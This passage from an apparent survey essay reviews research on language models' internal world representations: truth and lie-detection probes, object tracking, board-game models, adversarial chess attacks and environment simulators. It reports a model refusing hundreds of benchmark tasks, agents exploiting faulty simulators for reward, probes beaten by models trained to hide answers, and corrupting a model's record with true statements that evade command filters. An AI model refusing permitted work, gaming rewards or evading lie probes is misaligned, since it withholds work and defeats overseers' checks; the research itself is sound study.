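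Some evidence suggests that pressure in a conversation can affect a model's internal representation of what is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked a truth probe during dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. It also describes an experiment in which two language models worked together and one's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true.

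Tests with only two possible answers have another problem. If a model has been told to lie, a probe can find the truth by detecting the planned answer and reversing it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a probe scored 0.985 by reading the model's output but fell to chance when a test separated what the model recognised as correct from what it was going to output. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on texts with no instruction to lie and reading the activations at the words of the story itself.

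Dingeto's own method borrows from a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the activations at the end of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, it computes the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

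w = average of (x_right − mean of x_wrong)

For a new question, the method picks the option whose activation x has the largest dot product with w. Across eight models told to contradict what they knew, it found the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On questions the models could not answer even without that instruction, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time.

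Dingeto also checked that the model uses this direction. Adding w to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9b choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the internal record survived an order to conceal it, even in a test with four options. However, the test mostly covered facts the models had learned in training, and the order did not contradict them. Dingeto warns that a model trained to hide its recognition can defeat the method.

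### Do hidden states know more than the answers show?

Results like these have encouraged the broader claim that models encode more information than they express. To test it, researchers have to decide what counts as expressing information, because a model's output includes more than its text. Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and these scores can contain information that the chosen token does not.

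Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, though half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one about 96% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

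The model seemed to be hiding a good judgement behind a useless answer. But most of that judgement was already in the logits. When only two answers are allowed, the model's answer depends on the margin

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

and it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones, but all the margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, with no access to the model's activations. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mainly because the examples shifted the margins until they centred on zero.

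The probe's remaining advantage over the margin shrank as the models grew, from 0.076 in the smallest to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Part of the probe's score also came from cues other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817, so many false conclusions must have looked implausible on their own. But when the false conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model was doing some checking against the premises.

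Other recent papers report similarly small gains from using activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based on features of the prompt. The activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared probes with information from the model's output. Adding activations to that information improved AUC by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by no more than 0.004 on a task where the output information was nearly enough by itself.

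There is also evidence that models' activations hold information missing from their answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) asked models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to estimate economic statistics. A linear model trained on their activations with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than their text did, especially for less common statistics. The comparison favours the linear model, because it also learns typical values from the labelled examples. But some of the gain appeared without labelled data for the statistic being estimated, so this advantage cannot explain all of it.

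The largest gap comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Much as Dingeto did, they used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers. They then scored answers along the direction of that difference on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that many people get wrong. This chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time in five models, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

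But a direction found on science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of the models the directions for different kinds of question were almost at right angles. If the method detected a general representation of truth in the model, its directions should transfer better between datasets. The method may partly be learning what right answers look like in a particular test. Armstrong and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as evidence that models represent several kinds of correctness separately.

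Activations often contain information that the text doesn't show, but in the most carefully controlled tests, which used small models and artificial tasks, the output scores contained most of that information too. In the experiment with the opposite instruction, Feng and colleagues compared the probes only with the model's answers. The right comparison would also include its output scores, since the true country might have been easy to recover from them without a probe.

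### When objects move

Alice and Bob stay where they are. To simulate a world, a model also has to handle change, and Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with a task about boxes. In one of their examples, an apple is in Box 0, a peach is in Box 1, and a clock and a jar are in Box 2. Four more boxes hold one object each. Then three things happen:

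1. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, which now holds the peach and the watch.
2. Someone removes the jar from Box 2, which leaves the clock.
3. Someone moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1.

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

A model could solve this by keeping an inventory of all seven boxes and updating it after every sentence, as the strong reading of "simulates" requires. Or it could collect the information relevant to Box 1 only when it reaches the query about that box. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the activations at the final "the". One set predicted which box held each object, and the other predicted only whether each object was in the queried box.

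In CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on computer code, the probes for the whole world stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. The probes for Box 1 alone reached nearly 90%, where guessing would give 50%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. So when the models answered, they had information about the box in question, but the probes could not reliably read the contents of the other boxes.

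Tang and colleagues concluded that the models collect the relevant sentences in parallel once they know which box matters. They probed the box numbers in each sentence for a local record of contents, such as what was in Box 1 after the watch went in, and these probes also did badly. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they listed belonged there. If the models had instead worked through the changes one by one in successive layers after the question arrived, earlier contents of the box should have been readable in earlier layers, but they weren't.

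This fits the lookup that Feng and colleagues described for Alice and Bob. The network stores binding information at each sentence and matches it up when it reaches a question. When a sentence adds an object to a box, the network transmits the object's position using nearly the same directions in activation space as for the objects that were there at the start.

The result is evidence against the strong reading, but the evidence is limited in two ways. A linear probe can miss a record that the network stores in a more complicated form. The models also did the task poorly in the setting where the experimenters probed them, and models that track objects well might work differently. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama listed a box's contents exactly in only 13% of cases after a single change to that box. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 29% of cases, and in 91% when the prompt included two worked examples.

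### A removal that applies everywhere

Removing an object is harder for a model to track than adding one, because the text mentions the object but the model must not name it. Tang and colleagues found that models handle removal with a kind of tag. When a sentence describes someone removing the jar from Box 2, the activation at "jar" in that sentence carries a signal that later makes the model less likely to name a jar.

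The tag doesn't depend on the box. When the experimenters erased the signal at the word "jar", CodeLlama went back to listing the jar. A probe could also read the removal at the box number, but erasing the signal there had no such effect. The signal at the box number would have let the model remove the jar from one box only, but this is another case in which a probe can read information that doesn't influence the output.

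In the original task, each object appears in only one box, so despite this flaw, removing the jar from the whole world gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the answers would differ. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
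| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, then asks about the box with the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill; the text removes one pill, then asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it into another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

Whether the models were wrong in the first situation is debatable. A sentence about removing the hat from Box 0 implies that the hat was there, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the text named the wrong box and that the hat is gone. Losing track of a pill is clearly an error, because nothing that happens to the pill in one box should affect the pill in the other. The models still lost the other pill in a quarter to a half of the texts.

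Erasing the tag in the failed cases brought the missing object back about 60% to 75% of the time in the first two situations. This is good evidence that the tag caused most of those errors. Erasing the tag helped less with the peach, where the model also has to work out which event came last.

We learn more about manipulation from these failures than from the opposite instruction. Tang and colleagues were not studying attackers, but their texts show how someone could corrupt a model's record using only true statements and no instructions. For example, someone who can add a line to a stock list could truthfully record that an item has left one warehouse, and the model might then overlook an item of the same kind in another. A filter for suspicious commands would not catch this. The error also breaks the rules of the world the text describes, so these models are not sound even for a world of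 seven boxes.

### Tracking swaps without going step by step

Models can learn a more systematic method when their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the order of the objects after each one.

The obvious method is to update the order one move at a time. In a transformer, each update would need the result of the previous one and therefore a later layer, so 100 moves would take about 100 layers. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model worked this way. The models combined neighbouring moves first. Suppose the objects are A, B and C, the first move swaps the first two objects and the second move swaps the last two. The order goes from ABC to BAC to BCA. Together, the two moves send the first object to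 the end, and this holds whatever the starting order was. A network can therefore combine moves 1 and 2 while it combines moves 3 and 4, then combine the two results:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each layer doubles the number of moves that a single activation can summarise. After 7 layers, one activation can cover 2⁷ = 128 moves, enough for the whole sequence.

Some models added a shortcut. After an even number of swaps, only three of the six possible orders of A, B and C can occur, and after an odd number, only the other three. These models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which ruled out half the orders, then used the pairing method for the rest. Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence for this by copying activations between runs and by training probes, and both results matched the predicted doubling from layer to layer. The models with the shortcut generally coped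 less well with longer sequences. Even the others were close to perfect only up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly.

These models track the state of a small world by combining the events and applying the result to the starting order only at the end. They don't update the state after each event, as in the rule sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, eₜ₊₁) from the strong reading. Their method still counts as a model of how the world changes, so we should be wary of treating step-by-step updating as the only real form of simulation.

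Tang and colleagues suggest that their models did nothing so systematic because the sentences about boxes name every object that moves, so a model can do much of the task by finding the name and copying it. Training also matters, because Li, Guo and Andreas rewarded their models for giving the correct order after every move, and a network that has to output the order will learn to represent it. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

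### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old or small. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives results for four recent ones: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its test, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables never change once set. At the second, a new value replaces the old one, as when a story says that the key is now on the shelf. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when someone adds five coins to a pile. At the hardest, variables can also swap values, as when a story says that someone exchanged the contents of two drawers but doesn't say what was in them.

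All four models did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, dropping to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. So a recent model should have little trouble with Mara's key, even in a long story, as long as the text keeps stating where the key is. It becomes unreliable when it has to work out the present state from a long chain of changes that each depend on the one before. Transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on the test had a similar weakness, and did poorly at the hardest level even on texts of the lengths used in training.

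Presentation also mattered, at least in open models with up to 7 billion parameters, which did much better when the changes appeared in the format of a familiar benchmark than when the same changes appeared as edits to a spreadsheet. A model that tracked only the underlying state would do equally well in both formats. An attacker who can choose the format can easily make tracking less reliable.

StateBench scores only the answers, so it can't show whether the newest models keep a running inventory. It also doesn't include removals like those in the box task, so it can't show whether removing one pill still makes the models lose track of the other.

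## Maps and game boards inside models, and how adversarial moves expose their errors

Stories about boxes are imperfect tests because people can disagree about what a sentence implies, as when someone removes a hat from a box that never held it. Board games and street maps have exact rules, so an experimenter can work out the true state after any sequence of moves and check every continuation against it. Researchers have therefore trained networks only on sequences of moves or turns, then looked inside the networks for a representation of the board or map. They have found and edited representations of game boards, but they have also found that an opponent who plays only legal moves can make a highly accurate chess model play illegal ones.

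### A board that experimenters could edit

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, so it doesn't show each disc's current colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such transcripts. The network never received a board or the rules, yet probes could recover the state of the board from its activations.

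*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how the experimenters then edited that record. They changed the network's activations to fit a different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. This is evidence that the record affects the output, as the middle reading of "simulates" requires.

The first successful probes were nonlinear, so they didn't show how simply the network stored the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe can read the board in that form, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to control the moves. A probe can therefore miss information that the network stores if the experimenter's categories differ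 from the ones the network uses.

### Places and dates in a language model

Othello-GPT was trained only on games. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama 2, which Meta trained on ordinary text. They ran it on the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On places that the probes had not trained on, they reached 0.88 to 0.91. For the years in which historical figures died, they reached 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

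Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this result needs a language model. He used *static word vectors*, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, based on the words that tend to appear near it. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors, so no network processed the name. Linear probes on these vectors still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

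The vectors can do this because the words people use vary by region. Names of places further east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Together, these similarities give a rough idea of where a place is.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tested static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which give each place its own vector. The table compares the representations on places that have an article vector. The middle column shows how well each representation ordered places within the same country, where 1 would be perfect.

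| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for identified places | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

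Identifying the place closes about 70% to 75% of the gap in R² between the averaged word vectors and Llama 2. For years of death, it closes nearly all of the gap, bringing R² to 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2. Llama 2 is still much more precise about places, with a median error less than a third of that of the static vectors.

These results are less map-like than their R² scores suggest. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its country would score 0.96 or more, so a high score mostly shows that a representation can be used to sort places by country. When Barenholtz trained the probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth, every representation did worse than guessing the average.

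The comparison gives the static vectors an advantage because someone has already identified the right place for them, whereas Llama 2 has to work it out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz concludes that successfully reading locations from a language model, even for new places, isn't enough to show that it has a map, though he doesn't conclude that it lacks one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition avoids mistaking successful reading for a map by excluding anything that an equally simple function could compute directly from the input.

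The result does not undermine the evidence from interventions and behaviour, including the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board. An average of static vectors also ignores the order of the moves, which affects the colours on an Othello board.

### Editing where an object is

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, intervened on how a general language model, a post-trained 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, represented the positions of objects. Their texts described objects with sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. The researchers then added the direction for a chosen relation, such as "left", to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was.

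The answer matched the added direction in 74% of 600 trials. It always matched for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62% of the time for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was harder because the phrase is spread over several tokens.

This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits. A vector added just before the answer could simply make the word "left" more likely, without changing any record of where the cup is. A better test would edit the record of the cup's position at the words of the story, then ask a question that depends on it indirectly, such as which object is highest. Swapping the binding parts of Alice and Bob came closer to this because it edited the record at the names.

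Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the directions add as they do in real space, so that the direction for "above and right" is the sum of those for "above" and "right". In a small subspace that captures most of the variation between relations, the sum was on average only 6° from the model's own direction for the combination, but in the full activation space it was 67° away. The model may have a tidy spatial layout in a few dimensions, but most of what distinguishes these activations lies outside it.

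### Testing for the rules behind the moves

A network can produce legal moves without having learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a "model" that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, gives a legal move in more than 99% of states.

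They define success more strictly. Let q be a state of the world, L(q) the set of all continuations that are legal from q, and s any sequence of moves that leads to q. A model has recovered the world's rules if

continuations the model allows after s = L(q)

for every such q and s. In practice, researchers have to choose a minimum probability above which a model counts as allowing a continuation.

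A model that allows exactly the legal next moves after every sequence meets this definition. But one that nearly always predicts a legal next move may be far from meeting it, because two different states can have the same legal moves for a long time. In the giant Connect Four game, the difference between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two ways. Their *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that such a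 continuation exists for any two distinct states in a minimal description of the rules.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the tests showed that the transformers had not recovered the street map. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The transformers' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours, which a driver with an accurate map could have handled by finding another route.

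Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that training a network to predict several steps ahead, which might be expected to help by making it look beyond the next turn, can also teach it illegal shortcuts. Their smallest example has two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict one step learned to go from A to C. A model also trained to predict two steps became more likely to go from A to D, a move that never occurred in its training data. Because C and D both lead to E, training on one route also strengthened part of the other.

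Zhong and colleagues added penalties that keep each longer prediction close to the network's actual activations at the later step. They report that the networks then produced more legal routes and were more robust to perturbations, including on the taxi data.

### What a network carries over to a new task

If a network has learned how a world works, it should be able to use that knowledge for something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test. They train a network further on many small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on the state of the world, and then look at how it labels new inputs. If φ(x) is the state that input x leads to and m(x) is the network's prediction, a network that has learned the world should tend to satisfy

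φ(x) = φ(x′) ⇒ m(x) = m(x′)

and should usually give different predictions, over many datasets, when the states differ.

Their best-known example is a transformer trained on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance makes no difference. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law.

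This shows that the transformer did not use Newton's laws when it learned the new task, but it may still have some model of orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' paths from geometry before Newton explained them with forces, and a network might do something similar.

Two transformers learned new tasks that depended on the state of an Othello board. The first had already been trained to predict Othello moves, while the second started from random parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.70 for treating transcripts that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. The second scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore gave the first transformer no advantage on the new tasks.

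Vafa and colleagues also trained a different kind of network to output the board itself. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board matched those on the true one. They suggest that networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves. That would fit with the earlier finding that editing a network's record of the board changes its moves, since the record may still be incomplete wherever the next move doesn't depend on it.

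Some networks initially keep information they don't need. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained tiny transformers on walks across a grid that had to end at a fixed point. Just after the first attention step, their activations gave the walker's position and the time, which are enough to predict the whole rest of the walk. Later layers converted this into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, predicted equally well without showing the position as a separate stage. Even perfect prediction therefore doesn't determine how a network represents the world, so researchers can't assume that a result for one design holds for another.

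### An opponent who plays only legal moves

Tests on typical sequences can miss rare errors, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for sequences that make a chess model fail. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) the move that the model plays. In this notation, the model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists

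A single counterexample is enough to show that a model is not sound. A sound model doesn't have to produce every legal move. Learning from examples alone to produce all and only the legal sequences is impossible in theory, even for some simple languages, but soundness is possible under reasonable assumptions.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using four training methods on each of six collections of chess games. Three collections contained games of random legal moves, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. The models trained on the largest collections scored very well by the usual measure, with between 99.75% and 99.98% of their moves legal on average.

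Each model then played Black in 1,000 games that started from the first 10 moves of a game in its training data. Black played the move that the model rated most likely. White had to play legally and won the contest if Black ever replied with an illegal move. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead. For each legal move a, it checked how much probability the model would give to its favourite illegal reply b, and chose the move that made this highest:

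a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

Here sa is the sequence s followed by move a, and M gives the model's probabilities. The table shows the results for a model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games. The last column is from a second experiment, in which Black sampled from the four most likely tokens at each step.

| How White chose its legal moves | Games with an illegal reply | With sampling |
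|---|---|---|
| The move the model itself rated most likely | 17% | 32% |
| The move the model rated least likely | 52% | 94% |
| The move that made the board probe most inaccurate | 54% | 71% |
| At random | 67% | 70% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97% | 96% |

None of the 24 models was sound, and more direct training in the rules did not solve the problem. Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to predict all the legal moves at once instead of the single move in the transcript. Against the models trained only this way on random games, the targeted opponent still succeeded in more than 99% of games.

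A rough calculation shows how little the average accuracy revealed. Suppose a model makes an illegal move 0.25% of the time, the worst rate among the models with the most data, and its errors are independent. Over 70 moves, the chance of at least one illegal move is

1 − 0.9975⁷⁰ ≈ 0.16

This is close to the 17% in the table for White's friendliest way of playing. To fail in 97% of games of that length, the model would have to make an illegal move about 5% of the time, 20 times as often. The targeted opponent causes failures this often because it keeps choosing positions where the model is weak.

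Models trained on good games seemed much less prone to illegal moves at first. The next-token model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess made an illegal move in 11% of games against random play and in just under 40% against the targeted opponent. But Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was mainly because the model kept games in familiar positions. When they started new games with 30 random legal moves by each side, the figures rose to 50% and 86%. The model had learned which moves good players make, which helps much less in choosing legal moves from positions that good players never reach.

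Game length exposed another shortcut. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models suddenly became very unreliable in longer games. The legality of a chess move almost never depends on how many moves came before, so a network that used only the board position shouldn't have this problem.

### The board that the models didn't consult

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. If the model used that board to choose its moves, an opponent could cause illegal moves by making the board inaccurate. This attack was fairly weak, and when it did succeed, errors in the board were usually not the cause. For the model in the table, 86% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

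Training the probe and the model together made little difference to soundness. The researchers also compared the direction in which small changes to the activations would most affect the probe with the direction in which they would most affect the predicted move. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. The researchers concluded that the board read by the probes had no causal role in most of the models.

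The chess results may differ from the Othello results because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. By that point, a network may already have used the board to choose its move, much as the image models had already used their object counts by the final layer. The chess results show that the last-layer board doesn't control the next move, but a board in an earlier layer might. Testing this would require editing the earlier layers.

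### From chess models to language models

Average accuracy and accuracy under attack measure different things. If D is the distribution of test sequences, they are

average accuracy = E over s ~ D of 1[m(s) ∈ W(s)]

worst-case accuracy = min over legal s of 1[m(s) ∈ W(s)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average can be 99.98% while the minimum is 0. Testing on more sequences from D gives a better estimate of the average, but it doesn't help much with an attacker who chooses sequences that D rarely produces. This is true of any model, including a large language model.

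The 97% figure doesn't carry over in the same way. Balogh and Jelasity tested one design, using models far smaller than current language models, and training on more games reliably made their models more robust. Their opponent also knew the exact rules and could see the model's probabilities for every possible reply. Someone attacking a chatbot usually can't see all of this, but can try many prompts. W(s) is the hardest part to transfer because nobody can list every acceptable next sentence in a conversation. Most uses of a language model therefore have no equally clear test of soundness.

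The attack method is still relevant to language models. White's moves were all legal and had ordinary meanings in the game, unlike the gibberish used in a non-semantic attack. Similarly, a true sentence about a removed pill made models lose track of another pill.

### Language models that play the part of the world

In some applications a language model has to simulate an environment explicitly. Developers want AI agents to practise on websites, computer terminals and other software, but real copies of these are expensive to build and run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead trains a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment. Given the history and the agent's latest action, the model writes what the environment would return, such as the contents of a file or the next web page.

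In an early test, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict how actions change the state of text games. Their paper, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, introduced the ByteSized32-State-Prediction benchmark for this task and concluded that GPT-4 was still an unreliable simulator.

Specialised training helps a great deal in worlds with simple rules. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested how well models predict the next state in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples, was exactly right 77% of the time. A model with only 7 billion parameters was right 99.9% of the time after training on 40,000 recorded sessions. A model trained the same way reached 79% in WebShop, a simulated online shop with a much wider range of possible responses.

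Accuracy on one step doesn't guarantee that a whole session will be realistic. Li and colleagues therefore let agents complete tasks inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They report the ratio

consistency = success rate of replayed actions / success rate of the agent acting in the real environment

For the 7-billion-parameter simulator, the consistency ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. The simulator had learned from sessions by GPT-4o, and weaker agents took actions that these sessions rarely contained. In a smaller experiment with a science game, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49, but it rose to 0.81 when the training sessions came from four different agents. The weaker agents were not trying to cause errors, so an agent that looked for the simulator's weak points would probably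 cause more of them.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a correct simulation. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a prediction can share most of its words with the real response and still lead an agent to a different decision, as when a predicted shop page is right except for the price.

Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GlobeBench* by checking the resulting state. They ran actions in real software or simulators with fixed rules, then asked 20 models to predict the result. The 1,632 tasks cover code, business software, games, science and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.4%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

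The score for Claude Opus 5.5 understates its ability to simulate, because the model refused 675 tasks and each refusal counted as a failure. Nearly all the refusals came from safeguards against cyberattacks. It solved about 45% of the tasks it answered, though these may have differed in difficulty from those it refused. The specialised *Qwen-AgentWorld* model scored 14.5%. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, whose own specialised simulator came 19th with 5.2%.

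The models did worst when an action changed something it didn't name. On average, they solved 43% of tasks in which the action changed nothing, about 27% in which it changed only what it named, and 5% in which it also changed something else. In one task, a model had to decide whether to approve requests based on a number that changed 49 times over 720 turns but never appeared in the text. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89 at the first request. Grok 4.6 lost track of it and got 262, though it applied the rules correctly to that value.

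The 5% figure probably exaggerates the weakness. Almost all the tasks in that group require long reports, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. If a report had 100 independent values and a model got each one right 97% of the time, it would get the whole report right only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Models solved 42% of tasks that depended on something at most 40 turns back and 11% of those that depended on something earlier. But this gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared tasks built from the same recipe, so the results don't show that distance makes models forget.

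GlobeBench measures only single steps from a correct history, so it doesn't show how errors build up when a simulator continues from its own mistakes. Saban and colleagues also warn that an agent trained inside a faulty simulator may learn to seek out its errors, because training rewards any action that the simulator wrongly allows to succeed. The agent would then behave much as White did in the chess experiments, even though nobody intended an attack.

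## How models handle fiction and tell it from fact

Language models learn from text that describes many different worlds, since it mixes news reports with novels, lies, jokes and honest mistakes. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing and what is true in that document. On the simulator account, it must be able to simulate invented worlds without confusing them with the real one. It could fail by stating fiction as fact, or by treating a real situation as a story in which nobody can get hurt.

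### Three right answers to one question

A novel might be set in an alternative France whose government moved to Lyon in 1940 and never went back. One character, Claire, has lived for years on a remote island, where somebody told her that the government had moved to Marseille. The question "What is the capital of France?" then has three right answers: Paris in the real world, Lyon in the story and Marseille according to Claire.

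A model needs all of them to continue the text well. If Claire writes to the government, she should address the letter to Marseille. If the narrator describes the ministers at work, they should be in Lyon. If the user then asks where the real French parliament sits, the answer is Paris. The model also needs its knowledge of the real world while it writes the novel, because the novel leaves most facts unstated. Readers will assume the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris, since nothing in the story has moved it.

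*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) has terms for part of this distinction. A statement's *factuality* is its agreement with knowledge of the world, and its *contextual truthfulness* is its agreement with the supplied text, which may be fictional. "The capital is Lyon" has only contextual truthfulness. Claire's "Marseille" has neither, but she should still say it. She also isn't lying, because the definition the paper adopts requires a liar to know the correct answer.

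Early tests found that many models could not maintain a consistent picture of even one world. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked nine language models a series of questions, and only two answered consistently. Stories by four of the models also followed very similar patterns, which Khatun and Brown took as a further sign that the models lacked the state that fiction requires. That inference is weak, since a model could track a story's world perfectly and still write the same plot every time. The models tested are also old by now.

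### Inferring the kind of document

A byline or a dateline can reveal a document's type, but so can the truth of what it has stated so far. Suppose that 90% of documents are reliable and that 95% of the statements in them are true. In the other 10%, only 40% of statements are true. Before reading anything, a predictor should expect a statement to be true with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90

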